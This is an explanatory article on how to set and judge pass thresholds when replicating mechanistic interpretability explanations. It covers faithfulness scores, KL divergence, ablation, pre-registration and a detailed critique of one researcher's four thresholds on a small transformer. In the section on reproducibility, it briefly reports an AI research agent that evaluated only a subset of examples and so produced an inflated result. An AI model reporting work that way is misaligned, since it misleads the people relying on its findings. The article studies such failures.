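# Pass thresholds set in advance for replicating mechanistic explanations of AI models

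## What is being replicated and how it is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which parts of a model produce a behaviour and what each part does. Researchers replicate an explanation by testing it again, on the same model or another one. A pass threshold is the number the new result must reach for the replication to count as a success. The field has no agreed standards for such tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes one consequence. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

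### A model, a task and a circuit

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

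The much-studied *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

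Their explanation is a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out the task. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. An explanation can also be a specification, or spec, such as a program or a simplified network, that runs on its own so that a researcher can compare its outputs with the model's.

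### Ablation and patching

Both techniques involve changing an activation and seeing how the output changes. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on a typical level of activation, so they used averages. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice. To test the circuit, they ablated the attention heads outside it and checked whether the model still favoured "Mary". They left the feed-forward blocks running, so the test gives little evidence about what those blocks contribute.

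Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first and saves the activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting one activation with the saved value. For the task above, the second prompt might have different names. If the output moves towards "Mary", the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

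Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, because corrupting one of them then changes nothing, though both matter. GPT-2 small has such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A threshold for ablation effects therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of ablation and the components that stay intact.

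### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or spec reproduces the behaviour of the full model. The 26-head circuit alone reached a logit difference of about 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%. Later work often normalises the score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit running alone, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses this formula and ablates by substituting activations from a counterfactual prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, but substitutes averages.

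The score depends on the baseline. Suppose the fully ablated GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 0.5 (an invented figure). The circuit's normalised faithfulness would then be 2.60/3.06, or 0.85, which is a different quantity from the 87% above. The score can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit difference, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. A rule of "at least 0.8" would pass a circuit that scores 1.5, even though it is a poor copy of the model.

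A worse problem is that an incomplete explanation can look very faithful. Wang and colleagues also tried a cut-down circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their preferred circuit's was off by 0.46. They distinguished the two circuits with a completeness test, which removes the same heads from a circuit and from the full model and checks whether they still behave alike. The cut-down circuit did clearly worse than the preferred one when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, even the preferred circuit differed from the model by as much as 3.09.

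The term "faithfulness" adds some confusion. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it as a distance, so lower is better. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often shift the score significantly. Another team therefore can't use "faithfulness of 0.8" as a target without knowing how the score was defined and measured.

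### KL divergence

The logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. On the sentences above GPT-2 small gave the correct name a probability of 49% on average, so about half of the probability lay elsewhere. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. For a distribution P and an approximation Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i))

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. Zero means that the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

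Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6), about 0.108, to the KL divergence. The second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), about −0.081, and the third contributes nothing. The total is about 0.027 nats. Both distributions rank the same token first, so a measure that compared only the top token would find no difference.

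Swapping the two distributions gives 0.029. The difference is small here but can be very large, since the divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. A threshold therefore has to specify the direction. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) put the model first and the circuit second, and average over many prompts. KL divergence penalises a circuit for overshooting as well as for falling short, which avoids the problem of scores above 1. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it also counts variation unrelated to the task.

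### Four meanings of "replicates"

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome, positive or negative, would count as evidence about the earlier claim. It rejects the usual view that replication means repeating a procedure to see whether the finding recurs. Its definition is helpful here because researchers use the word for four different tests of an explanation, and a failure counts against something different in each.

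The narrowest test reruns the same analysis on the same model and data to check the calculation. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that did this for 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, though many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages and code that did not run. In a more serious case, the rerun produced a correlation of 0.72 instead of the original 0.66. The agent that did the original research had evaluated only a subset of the examples.

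Another test keeps the model fixed and changes the inputs. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks, for instance indirect object identification with three people instead of two, and applied the circuit from one variant to another. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In the most striking case, the prompt listed objects and their boxes and asked what one box held. A circuit that scored 0.93 on questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though most people would call these the same task.

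Researchers can also search for the circuit again on the new inputs. If the two circuits then share few connections, that is weak evidence that the replication failed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models of the open Pythia family, varying the frequency of the words and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in their connections but were largely interchangeable in use. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

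Then there is the newly trained model. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and two seeds give two separate models with the same design and training data. Nothing ties the third head of a layer in one to the third head in the other, so the explanation has to say what should match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five candidates: the function of a component, its position, the point in training at which it appears, its relations to other components, and its geometry in the weights. He looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. They emerged at a similar time, around 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. A claim about timing would have replicated across these seeds where a claim about exact location might not. (Trott measured where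 the heads attend, which does not by itself establish what they do.)

The most ambitious test is whether the explanation holds in a different model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Their evidence was that intervening on the model's internal features changed the rhyme word only when the intervention was applied at the line break before the line began. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar intervention on four small open models, in seven combinations of model, feature-extraction tool and rhyme. In all seven, it worked at exactly one position, as in the original, but that position was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word, rather than at the line break. All seven would have passed a threshold based on how concentrated the effect is, although the evidence for planning depends on where the effect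 occurs. Jacopin does not call the result a refutation, which seems right, since the models were far smaller than Claude and he used a different method to find features.

### Thresholds for finding and thresholds for accepting

Many thresholds in interpretability papers are used to find a circuit rather than to judge one. ACDC, the automated method of Conmy and colleagues, for example, starts from the full model and goes through the connections one at a time, replacing what each carries with activations from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection. A higher τ gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit.

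τ limits the damage from one deletion, and the damage adds up over thousands of them. For the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues settled on a τ of about 0.0006. The resulting circuit kept 12% of the connections and ended up at a KL divergence of 0.28 from the model, more than 400 times τ. They had chosen τ carefully, by trying 11 values on a control condition and weighing circuit size against divergence on separate validation data. That procedure finds a reasonable compromise. It does not tell anyone whether 0.28 is close enough for the circuit to count as an explanation.

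Faithfulness targets are also used both to select circuits and to judge them. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target, usually at least 80%, on held-out data. The circuit then meets the target by construction, and the held-out data have helped to select it. An acceptance threshold has to be applied to a finished explanation, using data that played no part in finding it. Arora and colleagues use separate data at least in the first step, selecting components on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluating on 40 others. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids picking a cut-off by measuring faithfulness across many circuit sizes. This is a fair way to rank methods, but it doesn't establish whether a particular circuit is acceptable.

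When the threshold is set also matters, because someone who knows that a circuit scored 0.78 can find respectable reasons for a threshold of 0.75 or, if sceptical, for 0.8. Either way, the verdict adds nothing to the score. Researchers have the same freedom in choosing the metric, the type of ablation and the prompts, all of which affect the score. Pre-registration removes this freedom by having the researcher record the hypotheses, the analysis and the decision rule (the full procedure for getting from data to verdict), with a date, before seeing the deciding data. This does not improve a badly chosen threshold, but it lets readers see that the result had a real chance of failing. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer, argues that a claim which misses such a threshold has failed in a specific way, and that its author can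 no longer quietly replace it with a weaker one.

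## A worked case: four thresholds set for a small transformer

McCann, an independent researcher, worked with a transformer small enough to examine weight by weight. It has 104,448 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small, and two layers of four attention heads each. It represents each token as a list of 64 numbers. Because the model is so small and its task is artificial, McCann could set much stricter thresholds than anyone could for a language model.

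### The model and the spec

The input is a string of up to 62 tokens made of three kinds of brackets. At every position the model produces three outputs: one over tokens, one for the depth (how many brackets are still open) and one for whether the string is valid so far. After "( [ (" the depth is 3. After "( ]" the string is invalid whatever follows.

In McCann's explanation, one attention head in the first layer averages over the string so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The feed-forward block then multiplies this average by the number of tokens to get the depth, and sorts the result into one of nine values. After four opening brackets and one closing bracket, for example, the average is 3/5, and multiplying by 5 gives a depth of 3. A different head compares bracket types, and the feed-forward block flags any closing bracket of the wrong type. In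 the second layer, one head averages these flags and the feed-forward block marks the string invalid if the average is above zero, so a single mismatch keeps the string marked invalid from then on.

To compare this explanation with the model, McCann needed a spec. McCann first planned to write the algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, but gave this up, partly because such a program contains its author's beliefs about the task, which may differ from what the network does. McCann instead used the trained model itself (seed 0) as the spec, with its normalisation steps merged into the neighbouring weights and each part labelled with its role.

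Four more models, each trained from a different seed, served as replications. McCann copied the input and output weights from the seed 0 model into them and froze those weights, so training changed only the interior. Sharing these weights makes the models easier to compare, but it also makes the test easier than usual, because separately trained models normally share no weights.

### The four thresholds

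| Name | Quantity | To pass | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (behavioural) | Mean KL divergence over strings, positions and the three outputs | Below 0.0001 nats | The spec gives different outputs from the model |
| P (parametric) | Mean squared difference between the spec's weights and the model's, in the worst-matching weight matrix, after alignment | Below 0.001 | The spec gives the right outputs by different internal means |
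| C (causal) | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | Above 0.99 | The spec is wrong about how the parts influence the output |
| Pr (predictive) | Correlation between predicted and measured damage from ablation | Above 0.99 | The spec cannot predict what happens when a part is missing |

The case uses four thresholds because good behaviour is weak evidence that a model uses the proposed mechanism. A lookup table could pass B without counting brackets, and P, C and Pr are meant to detect this.

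P requires an alignment step because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two attention heads within a layer, reordering the neurons of a feed-forward block, or applying certain rotations and rescalings does not change the output. McCann therefore searched for the rearrangement of each replication that brought its weights closest to the spec's, then measured the remaining difference.

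McCann's two accounts define P differently. A blog post from May 2026, *Features of SAEs are universal*, describes it as the largest difference between any two corresponding weights, while the paper reports a mean squared error for each weight matrix. A mean squared error of 0.001 allows a typical difference of about 0.03 per weight, so the post's version is about 30 times stricter. The discrepancy did not matter here, because every comparison that failed P would have failed under both definitions, but a replication that passed only the paper's version would have had no clear verdict.

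### Results on the original seed

On ten million samples, B was 0.000174 nats, or 1.74 times the threshold. The token output had a divergence of 0.0000375, the validity output 0.000122 and the depth output 0.000363. Depth accounts for about 69% of the total. If the depth output had been perfect, the average would have been 0.000053, well below the threshold.

McCann traces the problem to the first feed-forward block, which turns a continuous quantity into nine separate depth values. The boundaries between these values are soft, so near a boundary the model splits its probability between two neighbouring depths. This seems a good explanation of the largest part of the miss. But McCann attributes the miss "exclusively" to the depth counter, which is too strong because the validity output was also above 0.0001. In the same sentence, McCann writes that the spec "passes" B.

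The score also depends on the mix of inputs. In McCann's results, B was 0.000242 on strings like those in training, 0.000249 on long strings of 50 to 60 tokens, and 0.0000168 on a third set labelled "comp". All five seeds would have passed on the third set alone. Training already included strings of 50 to 60 tokens, so the long set did not test generalisation. When McCann trained a model on strings of at most 48 tokens, its depth accuracy on the long strings dropped from 99.99% to roughly 95%. The explanation therefore describes how the model handles the lengths it trained on.

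Seed 0 had the best score of the five seeds. The other four, measured the same way, missed the threshold by factors of 1.81, 2.23, 3.20 and 4.40.

The remaining thresholds gave no information at this stage, as McCann acknowledges. P was exactly 0 because it compared seed 0's weights with themselves. C and Pr were 0.9996 and 0.9997, but the method used to predict the effects guarantees near-perfect agreement when the spec and the model are the same network. McCann did check that B and P can fail by testing a decoy with a damaged depth output, which scored 0.226 on B.

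### Results across seeds

The comparisons between seed 0 and its four replications were the real test of P, C and Pr.

| Seeds compared | B | P | C and Pr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.0000528 (pass) | 0.279 (fail) | 0.694 (fail) |
| 0 and 2 | 0.000190 (fail) | 0.280 (fail) | 0.541 (fail) |
| 0 and 3 | 0.0000263 (pass) | 0.298 (fail) | 0.631 (fail) |
| 0 and 4 | 0.0000235 (pass) | 0.264 (fail) | 0.524 (fail) |

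Three of the four pairs passed B. The pair that failed included seed 2, which also had the worst individual score. McCann again attributes the failure to the soft boundaries between depths.

P failed by a factor of 264 to 298. In the worst-matching matrices, corresponding weights typically differed by about 0.5. The largest mismatches were in the feed-forward block of the second layer.

A failure on P is harder to interpret than a pass. The score is the lowest error the alignment search found, so a low score proves that a good alignment exists, but a high one may mean only that the search missed it. The first search tried 32 configurations per pair and got no lower than 0.49 to 0.58. McCann then added a step that fine-tunes the rotation of the model's internal coordinates, and the error fell by about half, so the first search had not found the best alignment.

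McCann offers two reasons to think that further searching would not help. First, the search aligned seed 0 with itself with an error of only about 10⁻¹⁰, though that is a much easier problem because an exact solution exists. Second, McCann tried to reduce the differences in weights and in activations together, with five settings for the balance between them, and no setting cleared the threshold. Every run that gave any importance to activations ended up worse on both measures than the run that gave them none. McCann concludes that the best alignments for weights and for activations are far apart, with no useful compromise between them. That may be right, but the result also looks like an optimiser getting stuck. The rotation that best aligns the activations has an exact solution, so a run that gives almost all the importance to activations should at least come close to it.

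C and Pr are the same measurement in this comparison. Patching was meant to test at the level of connections and ablation at the level of components, but McCann ablated whole components for both when comparing seeds. The procedure correlates the ablation effects of ten components in seed 0 with those of the corresponding components in the other seed. The four thresholds therefore produced only three distinct results per pair of seeds.

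The correlations may be low because the models divide the work differently, or because the alignment matched the wrong components, for instance by pairing the depth-counting head in one seed with some other head in the next. The second explanation is plausible because the alignment failed P. McCann's labels describe roles rather than positions, so one could test this explanation by finding the depth-counting head in each seed from what it does and comparing those heads directly. Function is also the first of Trott's candidates for what should match between seeds.

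### The rotation account

The models behaved almost identically, but their weights and ablation effects differed. To explain this, McCann proposes that separately trained models compute the same function in different internal coordinates, related by a rotation. A feature such as "depth is 3" would then exist in both models but point in different directions.

The evidence comes mostly from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximately rebuilds any given activation by adding a few of them together. Its encoder determines which features are present and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions. Explained variance measures how well the rebuilt activations match the originals. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a negative score is worse than that.

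McCann trained an SAE on each seed and matched the features by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). At the later points in the network, at least 98% of features had a counterpart in the other seed with a similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.89. By this standard measure, the seeds had learned the same features. But when McCann applied seed 0's SAE to another seed's activations, explained variance was negative everywhere inside the network. With a larger dictionary, it fell as low as −6.56.

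McCann then ran 1,024 strings through both models and calculated the single rotation that best mapped one set of activations onto the other. After this rotation, seed 0's SAE reconstructed the other seed's activations with an explained variance of 0.976 to 0.990, within 0.025 of its score on its own model. The same pattern appeared in nine seeds of the Pythia model with about 70 million parameters, which share no weights. Explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 after. The rotations were about as large as random ones would be, averaging 31.99 on a standard measure of distance from no rotation, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation.

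The effect also appeared in Pythia, which counts in the account's favour because McCann developed it to explain failures in the small model. However, none of the four thresholds covered the account, so there was no pre-set test of it. Several of the results also support a weaker claim than "the same features, rotated".

In McCann's own noise baseline, seed 0's SAE reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The rotated activations scored only slightly higher, so most of the improvement after rotation could come from matching the mean and covariance, without the individual features matching. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that, in an artificial setting where the true features were known, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

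A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In the small model, the correlation between the same feature's activity in two seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 across different places in the network before rotation, and from 0.27 to 0.74 after it. In Pythia, rotation raised the correlation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. These gains are large but leave a good deal unexplained, and McCann accepts that a rotation accounts for most of the difference but not all of it.

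The 98% match is odd. If the activations of two Pythia seeds differ by a random rotation, the directions of their features should differ by the same rotation. Two random directions in Pythia's 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity of around 0.04, and even the best match among several thousand would be only about 0.2. McCann found average best matches of 0.91 to 0.93. The proposed explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders use rotated coordinates, but each decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations in that model's coordinates. One possibility is that the SAEs all started from the same random directions and did not move far from them, in which case the match would reveal little about the models. The match is also higher than other work would suggest. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on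 the same activations from the same model with different random seeds. In one case, with a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Their model and dictionary were far larger, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Rotation also fails to explain the low scores on C and Pr. If two models differed only in their internal coordinates and the order of their heads, removing corresponding heads would do the same damage in both, because the rest of each model would be rotated to match. The correlation would then be close to 1. The observed correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 must come from something else, such as functions being divided differently among components or components being badly matched.

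McCann also applies the account to steering. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making its text more positive. In the small model, a vector for depth worked equally well in other seeds, which makes sense because the frozen output weights fix the direction of depth. Other vectors needed a higher dose or had unexpected effects. McCann describes all three vectors tested in Pythia as having "inverted" effects in other seeds. But the measurements were of KL divergence, which is never negative, so they show that the vectors changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in the other seeds, not that the change went in the opposite direction. The obvious remedy is to rotate the vector first, and *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that this will work.

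### What B measured

McCann defines B as the KL divergence between the spec and the model. For seed 0, the spec is the model, so the divergence would be zero, as P was, and 0.000174 cannot be that quantity. McCann states elsewhere in the paper that B was computed against the algorithm's correct answers. This fits the reported cause of the miss, which is that the model spreads its probability over neighbouring depths. According to McCann, the spec has exactly the same soft boundaries, so they could not have caused a divergence between the two.

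The confusion may come from the original plan, which was to use a program written in RASP. That program would have given the correct answers, so divergence from the spec would have been practically the same as divergence from the correct answers. The two became different when McCann replaced the program with the trained model.

If the correct depth is treated as certain, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that depth. A value of 0.000363 then corresponds to a typical probability of 99.96%. B on seed 0 therefore measures how well the model does its task. It supports the behavioural claim that the model computes bracket depth and validity, but it would be the same for any equally accurate model, whatever its mechanism.

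In the comparisons across seeds, B appears to be yet another quantity. Seed 3 scored 0.000181 on its own and seed 0 scored 0.000174, but the pair scored 0.0000263. That would make sense if the paired score compares the two models' outputs with each other. Both models split their predictions between the same neighbouring depths, so they resemble each other more than either resembles the correct answers. On that reading, the 0.0001 threshold applied to accuracy in the first table and to similarity in the second, so three passes in the second are compatible with all five models failing in the first.

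None of the four thresholds tested McCann's explanation on the model it was written for, because B measured accuracy and the other three compared seed 0 with itself. The explanation, in the ordinary sense, consists of the labels, such as "this head counts depth". None of the four scores uses the labels, so McCann could have shuffled them at random without changing any score.

### Changes to the plan

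Besides replacing the spec, McCann made several changes after setting the thresholds, and disclosed them.

The regulariser, a penalty used during training to constrain a model's weights or activations, changed because the original one made the threshold for B unreachable. Changing the model and keeping the threshold is reasonable when the aim is to build a model that one can explain. But McCann therefore already knew something about what determined B when the final models were trained, so its value was not entirely an open question.

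The method for predicting effects also changed, with larger consequences. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a change by extending a straight line from the slope of the model's output at its current activations. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 in the five seeds, so C would have failed badly. McCann switched to integrated gradients, which follows the slope along the whole path from one activation to the other, and the correlations rose to at least 0.9995. The switch was technically justified, because a straight line poorly predicts the effects of large changes in a fully trained model. But the new method could not fail within a seed, so the threshold of 0.99, which was left unchanged, no longer tested anything.

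The sample for B shrank from a hundred million to ten million to save computing time. McCann estimates the resulting error at well under 5%, too little to affect a miss of 74%. The paper also mentions in passing a "corrected definition" of B, which suggests that the quantity itself changed. This change most needs explaining, because the meaning of a 0.0001 threshold depends on the quantity it limits.

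### The record of the thresholds

McCann calls the thresholds pre-registered and writes that they were fixed before any results were seen. The paper refers to an earlier "position piece" that set the sample size at a hundred million. Its reference list includes no such piece by McCann, and searches found no public copy or dated registration. The blog post links to a code repository for the "pre-registered thresholds" but gives no date for them. A repository can record when a file was added, but this is weaker evidence than an entry in an independent registry because the dates come from authors' own computers and authors can change them later.

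Readers therefore have to rely largely on McCann's word for the order of events. The results lend it some support. Someone who chose the thresholds after seeing the data could have set B at 0.0002 and reported a pass on seed 0, and would have had little reason to include a threshold on weights that every replication missed by a factor of more than 250. This argument covers only the threshold values, not the definitions and methods, which did change. A dated copy of the original plan would show exactly how they changed.

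## Setting a KL-divergence threshold

McCann's limit of 0.0001 nats apparently applied to one quantity within a seed and to a different quantity between seeds. This is an easy mistake to make with KL divergence, because the score depends on the direction of the comparison, which outputs are averaged, how they are averaged, and which tokens are counted. A researcher has to specify all of these before choosing a threshold.

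### Direction

KL(model ‖ circuit) weights each token by the probability the model gives it, so a circuit scores badly if it gives little probability to a token that the model rates as likely. It penalises a circuit only mildly for favouring tokens to which the model gives almost no probability, because the misplaced probability has to come from other tokens. Mechanistic Validity's *D03 — KL Divergence*, a reference page on circuit metrics, incorrectly states that there is no such penalty. Suppose a circuit moves half of its probability onto a token to which the model gives one chance in a million. KL(model ‖ circuit) is then about 0.69 nats, while KL(circuit ‖ model) is about 6.2. An additional limit on KL(circuit ‖ model) is therefore useful for anyone worried about a circuit producing outputs that the model never would.

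A circuit's probabilities come from a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so the KL divergence between circuit and model is finite in both directions. An explanation written as an ordinary program puts all its probability on one answer, while the model always leaves a little for the others, so KL(model ‖ program) is infinite on every input and KL(program ‖ model) is finite. McCann defined B with the spec first and accepts that it can be infinite, arguing that a spec that gives zero probability to the model's preferred answer doesn't explain the model. That is a good argument for putting the model first, because with the spec first, B becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to the spec's answer.

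A researcher who wants the model's distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence can assign a tiny probability to answers the program rules out, but must also fix that probability in advance. If the model gives 0.1% to a wrong answer, a program that gives it one in a million scores 0.006 nats, and a program that gives it one in a trillion scores 0.020. A threshold of 0.01 would pass the first program and fail the second, although both predict the same answers.

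### What goes into the average

Many circuit tasks have a single answer at the end of the prompt, so Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the divergence only at the final position. McCann averaged over every position and all three outputs. The token output, which only repeats the current token, lowers the average. Without that output, seed 0 would have missed the threshold by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.74. A separate threshold for each output would prevent easy outputs from offsetting hard ones.

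The same problem occurs within a single output. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) notes that an overall average can hide differences between contexts and tokens, so it also calculates the divergence separately for categories such as nouns, verbs and function words. For a circuit, the natural categories are the prompt templates.

An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose the model assigns 98% probability to the right name and 2% to the wrong name on every prompt. One circuit matches the model exactly on 99 prompts out of 100 and swaps the two probabilities on the other one. The divergence on that prompt is 3.74 nats, so the average over all 100 is 0.037. A second circuit that assigns the right name 91.6% on every prompt has the same average. Only the first circuit ever favors the wrong name, and it does so with 98% probability on 1% of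 prompts. If those prompts have something in common, the explanation is probably missing a part.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such prompts in three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured KL(model ‖ circuit) on all million pairs. The corrupted prompts supplied the activations for the ablated connections. The circuit for indirect object identification averaged 5.15 nats, with a 99th percentile of 9.25 and a maximum of 14.64. Its worst failures often involved a kiss or a necklace, a pattern that the average does not reveal. The paper suggests that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

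A decision rule can limit both the mean KL divergence across prompts and a high percentile. The maximum is less suitable because it tends to rise as the researcher adds prompts.

### Full vocabulary or answer tokens

On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small assigns a probability of about 49% to the right name and 1.4% to the wrong one. If a circuit halves both probabilities, the divergence over the two names alone, rescaled to add up to 100%, is zero because their ratio hasn't changed. Over the full vocabulary, it is at least 0.15 nats. This difference matters when explaining why the model predicts a name at all, but not when explaining only how it chooses between the two. The threshold should therefore apply to the version that matches the claim being tested, and reporting the other as well takes almost no extra work.

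*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) narrows the comparison further by checking only which of a fixed set of candidate answers ranks first. This check is easy to interpret but ignores confidence. It may still be the better choice for models that are almost certain of every answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which uses KL to study written reasoning, found the measure unstable on a model whose answers had become nearly deterministic after reinforcement learning. Large KL values seemed to come partly from comparing two sharply peaked distributions, not only from the effect under study.

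### From nats to probabilities

Few people have an intuition for nats. Pinsker's inequality translates them into probabilities. For any event A, such as the next token being "Mary" or being any name,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible shift in any event's probability |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 16 |
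| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 35 |

The inequality can also be used to set a threshold from the largest tolerable shift in probability. If shifts of up to 5 percentage points would not matter for the intended use, a threshold of 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats, guarantees that no event's probability shifts by more than that.

When the KL is averaged over prompts, Pinsker's inequality bounds the average shift, not the shift on each prompt. For the erratic circuit above, it limits the average shift to 14 points, but the probability of the right name shifts by 96 points on one prompt in a hundred. The bound can also be very loose. If the model gives some token a probability of 1% and the circuit gives it one in a billion, the divergence is 0.15 nats. The inequality would allow a shift of 27 points, but the largest actual shift is 1 point. Passing the threshold therefore guarantees a small average shift, but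 a circuit can fail even when its average shift is small.

Mechanistic Validity's page gives these rules of thumb without deriving them: a KL divergence below 0.01 nats is a near-perfect match, 0.01 to 0.1 is a good circuit, and 0.1 to 1 indicates missing components. A divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a probability to shift by about 7 percentage points, so "near-perfect" overstates the match for some purposes.

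### Anchoring the number

Replicators can derive a candidate KL-divergence threshold from the size of the shift in probability they are willing to tolerate. They can then take a few other measurements on the same prompts to check whether passing that threshold would be informative.

One reference point for the threshold is the KL after full ablation, when every connection carries corrupted or average activations. This is the score with no explanation at all. Another is the KL of random circuits with as many connections as the proposed one, which shows how much of the score comes from leaving that many connections intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 100 random sets for this comparison. If random circuits often pass the threshold, it is too lenient, even if it looks reasonable in percentage points.

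Without such figures, the 5.15 nats above is hard to interpret. An experiment by McCann gives a rough sense of scale. Replacing each of the six layers of a small Pythia model with its average output, one at a time, raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 5.1 to 6.0 nats. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Some researchers will prefer to state the result as a fraction of the fully ablated KL. They can either divide the average KL by the average fully ablated KL or compute the ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines this choice for other faithfulness scores. It attributes some prompts' very poor scores to the metric itself, because the effect in the denominator was close to zero. KL ratios would have the same problem on prompts where the fully ablated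 KL is close to zero, so dividing the averages is safer.

A threshold can also be based on the KL divergence between two training runs of the same model with different seeds. If a circuit is closer to its model than a second run would be, its remaining error is smaller than the variation between runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between seeds of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, or 0.28 nats per token at roughly four bytes per token. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart late in training differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, or 0.03 to 0.14 nats per token.

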